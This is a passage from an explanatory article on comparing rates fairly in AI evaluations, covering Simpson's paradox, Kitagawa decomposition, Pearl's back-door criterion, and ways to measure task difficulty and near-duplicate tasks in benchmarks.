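| 80 and over | 202 / 1,532 | 13.2% | 208 / 1,408 | 14.8% |
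| All ages | 357 / 8,026 | 4.4% | 1,023 / 44,672 | 2.3% |

Italy had the lower rate in every age group in which anyone had died. However, 60% of its confirmed cases were in people aged 60 or over, compared with 31% in China. Italy's population is older, with a median age of 45.4 against 38.4. In both countries, people over 60 had about twice the share of cases that they had of the population, so population age probably explains much of the difference in the age of cases. Testing policies and the amount of contact between generations may also have differed.

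One can check the effect of age by swapping the two countries' age mixes. With China's mix of ages and Italy's rates within each age group, the overall rate would have been 1.5%. With Italy's mix and China's rates, it would have been 5.6%.

The result of a split can go out of date. von Kügelgen and colleagues repeated the comparison with later Italian reports and found that Italy's advantage within age groups turned into a disadvantage around mid-March, when hospitals in the north were close to collapse. The gap between the overall rates grew from 2.2 to 9.5 points in three weeks, but the part due to age stayed between 3 and 3.5 points. An analyst who found in early March that age explained the gap and didn't check again would have missed a real deterioration.

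Splitting by age also doesn't correct for who got tested. On the Diamond Princess, a quarantined cruise ship, testing covered most of the people on board, and 318 of the 619 cases detected had no symptoms. Many countries would have missed such cases. The ship's low fatality rate at a given age is therefore weak evidence about the quality of care there.

### Autopilot and freeways

Car safety is usually measured in crashes per mile. The "tasks" are miles of driving, and some roads are safer than others. Tesla's Autopilot, an old but well-documented example, steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches and stays ready to take over. In Tesla's quarterly reports from mid-2018 to early 2021, the crash rate with Autopilot was on average 43% lower than with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

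Drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways, because Tesla recommended it only for freeways until near the end of that period. A study of 28 cars, most of them Teslas, found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour or more, compared with 30% of miles driven without it. Goodall used these shares to correct the comparison in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023). Tesla didn't publish crashes by road type, so Goodall also needed an estimate of how much safer freeways are. In a national study of ordinary drivers, the crash rate was 2.01 times as high on other roads as on freeways.

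In the first quarter of 2021, for example, Tesla's figures implied 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot. If f is the freeway rate, then

0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 23.9

so f is 22.3, and the rate on other roads is 44.9. In the national study, 28% of miles were on freeways. With that mix, Autopilot's rate becomes 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6. The rate without Autopilot hardly changes, from 48.8 to 49.5, because those drivers' mix was already close to the national one. Autopilot's advantage that quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%. Over all eleven quarters, Goodall found that the average advantage shrinks from 43% to 10%, and in two of them Autopilot has the higher adjusted rate.

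This is weaker evidence than the kidney stone table, which has real counts in every cell. Goodall had to assume that the ratio of 2.01 also holds for Teslas, with and without Autopilot, and the result is sensitive to this. Autopilot's average advantage would be about 26% with a ratio of 1.5, but with a ratio of 2.5 Autopilot would do about 6% worse than driving without it.

The result also depends on which crashes are counted. Tesla counted those in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed. Goodall took the ratio from a broader class of severe and police-reportable crashes, judging it the closest match to Tesla's definition. For airbag crashes alone, the national study found similar rates on freeways and other roads (29 and 26 per 100 million miles), and using a ratio based on those rates would leave Autopilot's advantage roughly unchanged. But the study recorded only about nine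 such crashes, too few for a reliable ratio. Tesla could resolve the question by publishing its crashes and miles by road type.

Goodall also adjusted for driver age. Only 0.7% of Tesla owners in a survey were aged 16 to 24, compared with 12% of licensed American drivers, and this age group crashes most often. Correcting for age raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. This changes comparisons between Teslas and other cars, but not the comparison between driving with and without Autopilot, because Goodall had only one age distribution for all owners and applied it to both.

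Even on freeways, the mix of driving may favour Autopilot, because drivers often switch it off to change lanes or prepare to exit, when crashes are more likely. Tesla attributes a crash to Autopilot if the driver turned it off less than five seconds before impact, but this corrects for only some of the difference. Tesla also revised its past reports in January 2022 to fit new categories, according to Goodall's *A Note on Tesla’s Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023), so an analyst who combines old and new reports has to check that the categories match.

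### Waymo's human benchmark

Waymo publishes its robotaxis' crashes and miles by city. Through June 2026, it reports 271.3 million driverless miles and 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers.

Waymo builds this benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that drivers never report to the police. Because crashes are more frequent in dense districts, it also weights each part of a city by the miles Waymo's cars drive there.

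| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Weighting the five city benchmarks by Waymo's miles gives 3.77, so the overall comparison uses the same mix of cities for people and robotaxis. Waymo also has the lower rate in every city. The mix of cities therefore didn't create Waymo's advantage, but it does affect its size. For Phoenix and Los Angeles alone, the reduction would be about 68%.

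If some of the 271.3 million miles were on freeways, Waymo is comparing those miles with human driving on city streets, where crashes are usually more frequent. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), a team at Waymo, have calculated separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets in Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas, for use in future assessments. But this mismatch can't explain most of Waymo's advantage. Even if 30% of its miles were on freeways and human drivers never crashed there, the benchmark would fall to 2.64, and Waymo's rate would still be 75% lower.

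The correction for unreported crashes is also uncertain, because the 32% is a national estimate and reporting varies from place to place. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and still finds an 82% reduction in those crashes.

Other differences remain within the strata. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the official mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day. The benchmark also covers all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones. It is therefore suitable for estimating how a city's crashes would change if robotaxis replaced average driving, but a benchmark of only sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a comparable crash rate for such drivers, or for taxis.

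Some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete, as Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group independent of Waymo, did its own analysis of the years 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes from the reports that robotaxi companies had filed with the federal government. They judged that a person would normally have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars driving themselves.

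Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The second figure is close to Waymo's own 82%, which is good evidence that the company's choice of benchmark didn't produce the result. The city figures for all police-reportable crashes vary more: 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. These are rough estimates because they are based on only 64 crashes across four cities, and Austin's is especially rough because Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024.

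IIHS is more critical of the federal reporting system than of Waymo. The system requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily and its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate the competitors' crash rates or split them by road.

### Dividing a gap between mix and performance

A split shows whether a comparison holds. It is often useful to know, in addition, how many points of a gap come from the mix. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for this in 1955, for questions such as how much of the difference between two death rates is due to age. In the form that Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) give in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, the gap between the headline rates of A and B is the sum of two components:

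mix component = sum over strata of (A's share − B's share) × average of the two success rates

performance component = sum over strata of (A's success rate − B's success rate) × average of the two shares

For the two support agents described earlier, with headline rates of 83% and 59%, the calculation is as follows.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix component | (0.9 − 0.4) × 92.5 = +46.25 | (0.1 − 0.6) × 27.5 = −13.75 | +32.5 |
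| Performance component | (90 − 95) × 0.65 = −3.25 | (20 − 35) × 0.35 = −5.25 | −8.5 |

A's easier work adds 32.5 points to its lead and its weaker performance subtracts 8.5, leaving the 24-point lead a manager would see.

Without the averages, the size of each effect would depend on which one is calculated first. Suppose an analyst starts from B's record. Switching to A's mix first adds 30 points, and then switching to A's success rates subtracts 6. Switching the success rates first subtracts 11 points, and then switching the mix adds 35. Both orders add up to 24 points, and each of Kitagawa's components is the midpoint of its two values. Von Kügelgen and colleagues instead measured both effects from China's starting point, so their −0.8 points for rates within age groups and +3.3 points for age add up to 2.5 rather than the actual 2.2.

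Applied to the earlier cases, Kitagawa's method gives these results in percentage points (some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding):

| Comparison | Gap | Due to mix | Due to rates within strata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A minus agent B | +24.0 | +32.5 | −8.5 |
| Keyhole operation minus open surgery, success | +4.6 | +9.9 | −5.4 |
| Men minus women, admission to six departments | +14.2 | +17.7 | −3.5 |
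| Italy minus China, deaths among cases | +2.2 | +3.1 | −0.9 |

The method needs only the shares and rates, not the individual records. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that this helps when privacy prevents publishing the records. An AI vendor could release these figures without exposing any customer's conversations. The same formulas can be used to compare one system across two months.

The task mix can also differ within a stratum, so the performance component may still include some of the effect of the mix. Finer strata reduce this error but leave fewer tasks in each.

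### When a split misleads

Some splits make a fair comparison unfair. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, argues that no statistical test can determine whether an analyst should trust the combined table or the separate ones. That depends on how the data came about, so analysts may need to draw opposite conclusions from two identical tables.

The figures for agents A and B can illustrate this with new labels. Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 customers to each agent, so that both get equally difficult questions, and an analyst sorts the conversations by length instead of difficulty.

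| | Short conversations solved | Long conversations solved | All solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 810 of 900 (90%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 83% |
| Agent B | 380 of 400 (95%) | 210 of 600 (35%) | 59% |

B again has the higher rate in both columns, but now A is the better agent. The problems were equally difficult, and A solved 830 while B solved 590. B's conversations are often long because it asks needless questions and misunderstands the answers. A comparison of only long conversations therefore tests B on many ordinary problems that A would have solved quickly, but tests A mostly on the hardest ones.

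Sorting cases by whether the agent escalated them to a person creates the same bias. An agent that hands over every doubtful case will have a higher success rate in the cases it keeps than an agent that attempts them, even if the second agent helps more customers.

Pearl's back-door criterion is a rule for choosing strata. To estimate how a choice, such as which agent to use, affects an outcome, an analyst can split by a single variable if it meets two conditions. The choice must not affect the variable, and the variable must block every "back-door" path, meaning every route other than the choice's own effect that could link the choice to the outcome. Stone size plausibly meets both conditions, since it existed before the operation and influenced both the doctors' choice and the chance of success. Conversation length fails the first because the choice of agent affects it. Similarly, if a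 drug works by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients with the same blood pressure after treatment would hide much of the benefit.

Splitting by a variable fixed in advance can still make a comparison unfair. Suppose a company flags tickets that are complex or come from its new German office, before any agent sees them. The German office uses agent B, the other offices use agent A, and both agents get equally complex tickets on average. Comparing the agents on all tickets is then fair. But among flagged tickets, all of A's are complex, while B's include every simple question from the German office, so B would look better even if the agents were equally good.

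The Berkeley and Covid splits seem to break Pearl's rule, because sex may affect which department a person applies to, and the country affects the ages of the patients. They are still useful because they answer narrower questions. The Berkeley split tests whether each department treated its male and female applicants differently. Von Kügelgen and colleagues explain that the university escaped blame because nobody considered the effect of department choice an unfair part of the admissions process. The split can't show whether something had discouraged women from applying to the departments that admitted the most people. The Covid split compares the risk to patients of the same age in each country, while the overall rates include the effect of Italy's older patients.

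The same distinction applies when users give a better agent harder tasks, so that the agent's quality affects the difficulty of its work. A manager who wants to know which agent would do better on the same task should still split by difficulty. This is safe as long as the evaluator judges difficulty from information available before the agent started, such as the customer's first message, and not from how the conversation went.

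## Measuring how hard the tasks are

To split a rate by difficulty, an evaluator needs a difficulty label for every task. There are four main ways to get one.

| Measure | Procedure | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human completion time | Skilled people do the task while someone times them | Many hours of skilled work, especially for long tasks | Slow people give up or run out of time, so hard tasks look too short |
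| Expert rating | People who know the work read the task and assign a level or a range of times | Minutes per task | The levels are coarse, and experts judge what is hard for people |
| Pass rates of a panel of other systems | Several other AI systems attempt the task | A full run for each system | Faulty tasks look hard, and tasks the systems have memorised look easy |
| Prediction from the task text | A statistical model estimates difficulty from the task's description | A little computing | The estimates are weak, especially for unfamiliar kinds of task |

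### Keeping the judged system out of the measure

The definition of difficulty given earlier rules out using the results of the system under test, but an evaluator who measures difficulty with a panel of agents can easily do this by mistake. Suppose three agents, X, Y and Z, each have a 50% chance of solving every task in a set, so no task is harder than any other. The evaluator labels a task easy if at least two of the three solve it, and hard otherwise. X will then solve 75% of the "easy" tasks and 25% of the "hard" ones, only because its own chance successes and failures helped determine the labels. A fourth agent, W, which is equally good but wasn't on the panel, will solve 50% of each. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that X is better than W at easy tasks and worse at hard ones.

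In a panel of several hundred systems, one system's results hardly affect the difficulty estimates. In a small panel, the evaluator should leave out every system being compared, and preferably their close relatives too. If the panel includes an earlier version of one of the compared systems, X, tasks that exploit a weakness of both versions will count as hard, and X will be penalized too little for failing them. Safety testers make the same mistake if they call a harmful request hard because the model under test refused it.

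### Pass rates and item response theory

The simplest way to measure a task's difficulty with a panel of AI systems is to calculate the share of them that solve it. This doesn't work well if different systems attempted different tasks. If half of a group of strong systems solve one task and half of a group of weak systems solve another, both tasks have a pass rate of 50%, but the first is harder.

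Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every task together. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the system's ability and β is the task's difficulty. The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A system has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, a 73% chance on a task one point easier and a 27% chance on a task one point harder. Only the difference between θ and β matters, so the evaluator can put the zero of the scale anywhere.

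The support agents A and B from the first example fit this model well. If A's ability is 0 and the difficulty is −2.2 for the easy tasks and 1.4 for the hard ones, the formula gives A success rates of 90% and 20%, as in the table. An ability of 0.76 gives B rates of 95% and 35%, which also match. A lead of 0.76 points in ability therefore accounts for B's advantage on both kinds of task. B's odds of solving any given task (successes divided by failures) are about 2.1 times A's.

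The method can work even when many results are missing. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) had outcomes for only 51% of the possible pairs of models and tasks. When they deleted half of those outcomes and estimated the difficulties again, the order of the tasks barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 means the orders are identical, and about 0 means they are unrelated). Their version of the model also gives each task a discrimination, which multiplies θ − β and measures how well the task separates strong systems from weak ones. If it is zero, strong and weak systems solve the task equally often.

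Panels are expensive for agents that work in many steps. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost of running one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, at $350 to $500, so a panel of ten would cost $3,500 to $5,000. The money is better spent on more systems than on repeated runs of the same ones, which usually give the same result. Using data from METR, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that when one AI attempted one task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

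A panel also can't measure the difficulty of a task that all its members fail. Such a task may be slightly too hard for them or impossible. Liu and colleagues left these tasks out of their analysis of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, because the difficulty estimates would have been unreliable. But an evaluator testing a model much stronger than the panel needs these tasks, because they may be the only ones that challenge it.

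### Time horizons

A Rasch score of 0.76 means little to someone who doesn't know the scale. METR therefore expresses ability in units of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time that humans typically take on tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's original method fits the following curve to each model's results:

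log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time. This is close to the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time in place of the estimated difficulty. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the right-hand side equals zero. For example, if a is 3, b is 0.5 and the time is in minutes, the horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. The AI model would have a 73% chance of success on a 16-minute task and a 27% chance on a 256-minute task.

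To find t, METR has software engineers attempt the tasks with the same instructions and scoring program as the AI. Each task typically gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A very slow person raises this less than they would raise an ordinary average. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had too few valid times and used an expert's value instead. When fitting the curve, METR also gives less weight to tasks from large task families.

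Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the people METR timed could drop tasks if they weren't making progress, and most had to stop after eight hours. Suppose five engineers would need 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours for a task. The geometric mean of their times is eight hours. But with an eight-hour limit, only the first three finish, and the task's recorded length is four hours. If another task takes each engineer a quarter as long, all five finish, and its length is correctly recorded as two hours. The harder task is therefore recorded as twice as long as the easier one, when it actually takes four times as long.

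METR (2026) explains that it left out the failures because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting every failure as evidence of a long task would then introduce a different error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28–47%, but changes the horizons' doubling time by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The bias therefore affects estimates of whether a model can do a day's work more than estimates of how fast models are improving. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

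Measured difficulty also depends on who is timed. METR timed skilled professionals, but the best engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster. METR estimates that different conventions for measuring human time could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. An evaluator can accept that variation as long as all the tasks follow the same convention.

### Where human time fails to predict difficulty

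Even when measured well, human time is only a proxy for how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested the proxy on METR's 228 software tasks and 26 AIs. They used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty for the AIs, and allowed any relationship between difficulty and human time in which difficulty never falls as time rises. Difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is therefore hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes three.

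This affects both time horizons and strata. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An evaluator who divides tasks into those under and over ten minutes may get two strata of nearly equal difficulty, so adjusting for them will make very little difference.

Nguyen and Fithian found that letting difficulty differ from human time moves horizons outside their confidence intervals for some of the six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. METR (2026) had considered such shifts relatively unlikely. These six are old models by now, and for the strongest models in the data, the choice of curve makes little difference.

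BRIDGE found a strong relationship between human time and task difficulty. Liu and colleagues estimated the difficulty of 170 METR tasks from AI results alone and compared it with the logarithm of human time. A straight line accounted for 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81), and each extra point of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. This is compatible with the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. METR's tasks take people anywhere from seconds to many hours, so the overall relationship can be strong even if human time is a poor guide to difficulty within a narrow range. Most real workloads cover a narrower range than METR's tasks do.

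The fit was also worse on Cybench. When Liu and colleagues used their line to predict how long people took on its tasks, the R² was 0.45, although 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the actual time. These figures exclude the tasks that no model solved, for which the method would probably have done worst.

Outside software, the time a task takes a human may not indicate how hard it is for AI at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies as evidence. In 2025, METR tried to repeat its analysis on video understanding and found a low correlation between human time and AI success. In 2026, Mertens and colleagues found that human time was also a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The earlier question about gift cards shows how this can happen, since an employee could answer it quickly but an agent could easily get it wrong.

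### When the measured tasks run out

Measuring how long tasks take people gets harder as models improve, because the tasks need to be longer. According to METR (2026), most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. The longest tasks in the data that Nguyen and Fithian used take about 30 hours. Having four people attempt one such task requires up to 120 hours of skilled work, and some of those people may fail.

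Evaluators rely more on expert estimates for the longest tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's set had few very long tasks and that the human completion times for those tasks were more often guesses. Cotra gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval is too wide to show whether the model can manage most of a working day or more than a week of work.

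Expert estimates are still better than nothing. Annotators sorted the problems in SWE-bench Verified into four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. Liu and colleagues found that the times they inferred from AI results rose from each range to the next, so the annotators' rough judgements evidently contained information about what is difficult for AI. But ranges this wide leave much of the variation in difficulty within each stratum.

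METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds harder tasks to the set. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more that are open-ended. METR also tested judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

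Models remain better at coding than at tasks that need judgement, perhaps because developers can train them more easily on work that a program can check. Two tasks that take a person equally long may therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model. An evaluator with long tasks should stratify them by how long a person would need and whether a program can check the result.

### Predicting difficulty from the text

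Running a panel is slow and timing people is slower, so a way to estimate difficulty from a task's description alone would be useful. Krsteski and Meyer (*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, 2026) tested this on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including coding, mathematics and web navigation. They fitted a Rasch model to the results of 497 agents to get each task's difficulty relative to others in its benchmark, then tried to predict that difficulty without using any results for the task.

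The predictor's inputs included the length and structure of the task description and how uncertain small language models were about each next word in a text reasoning about the task. The rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty was 0.40 for new tasks from benchmarks it had trained on and 0.23 for tasks from benchmarks it had never seen. Description length alone gave a correlation of about 0.1 in both cases. In a test with slightly different settings, the predictor correctly ordered 68% of task pairs from known benchmarks and 60% of pairs from unseen ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

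Grouping tasks by such weak predictions corrects for little of the difference in task mix. Suppose half of a set of tasks are easy and half are hard, and a predictor labels 60% of each kind correctly. If Agent A solves 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, it would solve 62% of the tasks labelled easy and 48% of those labelled hard. Much of the variation in difficulty is now within each group, and reweighting the groups can't correct for it.

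Ge and colleagues predicted the difficulty of coding tasks from the problem statement, the reference solution, the tests and the state of the code. The last three inputs improved the predictions. A support manager has less information to use, because a customer's question doesn't come with a reference solution.

A published accuracy figure for a difficulty predictor can be misleading. Ge and colleagues used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. The score is the agent's ability minus the task's predicted difficulty. Krsteski and Meyer showed that a predictor that gives every task the same difficulty still reaches an AUC of 0.715.

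The reason is that the score also includes the agents' abilities. Suppose a strong agent solves 80 of 100 tasks and a weak agent solves 20, and the predictor assigns every task the same difficulty. Every attempt by the strong agent then gets a higher score than any attempt by the weak one. A random success comes from the strong agent 80% of the time, and a random failure comes from the weak agent 80% of the time. If we pair a random success with a random failure, the success has the higher score 64% of the time and the scores are tied 32% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.80.

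In Krsteski and Meyer's data, assigning each task its benchmark's average difficulty raises the AUC to 0.806, and even the fitted difficulties reach only 0.937. Anyone buying a difficulty predictor should ask for its rank correlation within a benchmark, or at least for the AUC of a baseline predictor that ignores the task. Ge and colleagues did report such a baseline, and their predictors beat it.

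The main argument for predicting task difficulty is that it takes less compute than running agents on the tasks. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that ten agent runs on each of 100 tasks would use about 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while their predictor needs about four million.

One can also ask a language model how long a task would take a person. Liu and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, both now old. On SWE-bench Verified, the models' estimates were too similar to distinguish the longer tasks from one another. On Cybench, the models ranked the tasks by length roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times.

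### Faulty tasks that look hard

A panel's pass rate doesn't show why the systems failed. A task may require skill they lack, or its tests may reject correct answers. Item response theory assigns the task a high difficulty in both cases.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* had recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic problems. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July.

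An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. Both figures could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

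OpenAI describes four kinds of fault. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, such as a particular way of writing the code. Some instructions leave out a requirement that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer, and others point towards the wrong behaviour. These three faults make a task look harder than it is. The fourth is a test that checks too little, so an incomplete solution can pass and the task looks easier.

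Faulty tasks tend to end up in the hardest stratum, where they reduce the differences between systems. In a stratum of 30 tasks, 10 of them impossible, one system might solve 10 of the 20 sound tasks and another 15. Their true rates would be 50% and 75%, but their published rates would be 33% and 50%. A perfect system would score only 67%, and a reader might conclude that AI still can't solve hard problems.

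A score can also be too high to be credible. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of these passes came from tests that check too little. In other cases, the model's code may have happened to meet an unstated requirement or reproduced the original solution from the training data.

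Krsteski and Meyer suggest looking for faulty tasks by comparing predicted and actual difficulty, and give two examples from SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had already audited. Agents solved a task with missing instructions only 9% of the time, and it was 1.41 standard deviations harder than predicted. A task that OpenAI had linked to contamination, which means models had probably seen it in training, was 0.56 standard deviations easier than predicted. Both differences are in the expected direction, but two examples are little evidence, and since the predictor is weak, its own errors may explain most large differences. The method is useful for deciding which tasks to inspect first, but not reliable enough to justify deleting tasks automatically.

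Human testers provide a better check. If a skilled person can pass the tests using only the instructions the AI receives, the task is at least possible. This is a good reason to have people attempt the hardest tasks even when the evaluator doesn't need their completion times.

### Choosing a measure

For a support queue, expert rating is the best choice. Two experienced staff members can each read a random sample of customers' first messages and label every message easy or hard, without knowing which agent handled it or how the conversation ended. At a minute per message, 400 messages take about 13 hours of staff time. An AI classifier can then label the rest of the queue, if the company checks it against the staff's labels. To check the labels themselves, the company can send a small random share of tickets directly to staff and see whether they solve fewer of the hard ones. Handling time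 is less suitable because many tickets take between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found their flat stretch in software tasks, but there is no good reason to assume that time works better for customer questions.

The makers of a coding benchmark should estimate task difficulty from the results of a panel of AI systems, using item response theory. Programs can score the results, many systems have already attempted the popular benchmarks, and the fitted difficulties reflect what is hard for AI. The panel should exclude the systems being compared, and people should inspect the tasks that nearly every system fails and those that weak systems pass surprisingly often. Predicting difficulty from a task's text is good enough for choosing which draft tasks to try first.

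In a research laboratory, most tasks occur once and many are confidential, so a panel is rarely practical. Human time is the best available measure, despite its faults. The researcher should estimate it before giving the task to an agent. A job that took the agent hours looks long in hindsight, so a later estimate may depend on how the agent did, which would make the measure circular again. The laboratory should also time people on a random sample of tasks to correct the estimates, and record which results a program can check.

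A laboratory shouldn't assume that the relationship between task length and success rate on a benchmark holds for its own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's time horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation and from different standards of success, but it is far too large for a laboratory to assume that an hour of its own work is as hard as an hour of METR's tasks.

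## Measuring how new and how repetitive the tasks are

Even when two tasks are equally difficult, an evaluator can learn much less from one of them if it closely repeats other tasks in the evaluation, or if the system saw it in training together with the answer. Either problem can occur without the other. Sixty versions of a puzzle invented yesterday are repetitive but new to every system. A well-known bug in Django, a framework for building websites, may appear only once in a benchmark, but the fix may appear many times in models' training data.

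An evaluator needs to label each task with its novelty and its task family, meaning a group of near-copies or variants of one task. Novelty affects whether success on the evaluation predicts success elsewhere, while repetition affects how much each task should count and how precise the rate is. A task has high uniqueness if it is novel and doesn't belong to a large family.

### Finding near-copies

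Families are easiest to find when the tasks share a template. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the revised version of their time horizon paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) give the example of two tasks in the same family, making a 3-by-3 crossword and making a 5-by-5 one. They group tasks this way because a model's results within a family are correlated. The 228 METR tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed belong to 79 families.

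Tasks can also share a source. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 code repositories, but unevenly. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that Django supplies 231 of them, the mathematics library SymPy 75, and the web framework Flask one. Two Django tasks usually involve different bugs, so they aren't near-copies. But an agent that knows Django's code well has an advantage on all 231, so its results on them are probably related.

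If nobody recorded the template or source, the evaluator can compare the tasks' texts. A program turns each task into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then calculates the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) used this method to find near-copies of benchmark tasks in training data, and it works equally well within a benchmark. For two sets of programming problems, a language model checked the most similar pairs and judged between 60% and 85% of those with a similarity above 0.8 to be real duplicates.

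A threshold of 0.8 would therefore wrongly merge 15–40% of the pairs it selects, and it would miss any duplicates that score below 0.8. Similar wording doesn't guarantee a similar task. To test their own grouping method, Uzunoğlu and colleagues wrote questions along with paraphrases that need the same knowledge and other questions that share most of the words but have different answers. A good method has to group each question with its paraphrases and separate it from the questions that only share its wording.

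The threshold is best used to choose which pairs a person or a model should check. If a model does the checking, people should check its labels. Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand and found that their judge model marked different tasks as duplicates at most 5.5% of the time. But in one benchmark, it missed 30% of the pairs where one problem was part of a broader one.

The checkers also need a rule for what counts as a near-copy. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. The evaluator can then link every confirmed pair and treat each connected group as a family. Long chains need a second check, because task A may resemble B and B may resemble C even though A and C have little in common.

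### Three ways to weight a family

Suppose an evaluation contains 60 copies of one template, all of which an agent solves, and 40 distinct tasks, half of which it solves. Nguyen and Fithian describe three weightings, which give very different rates here. In the table, m is the number of tasks in a family.

| Weighting | Weight of each task | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per task | 1 | (60 + 20) / 100 | 80% |
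| Equal per family | 1/m | (1 + 20) / 41 | 51% |
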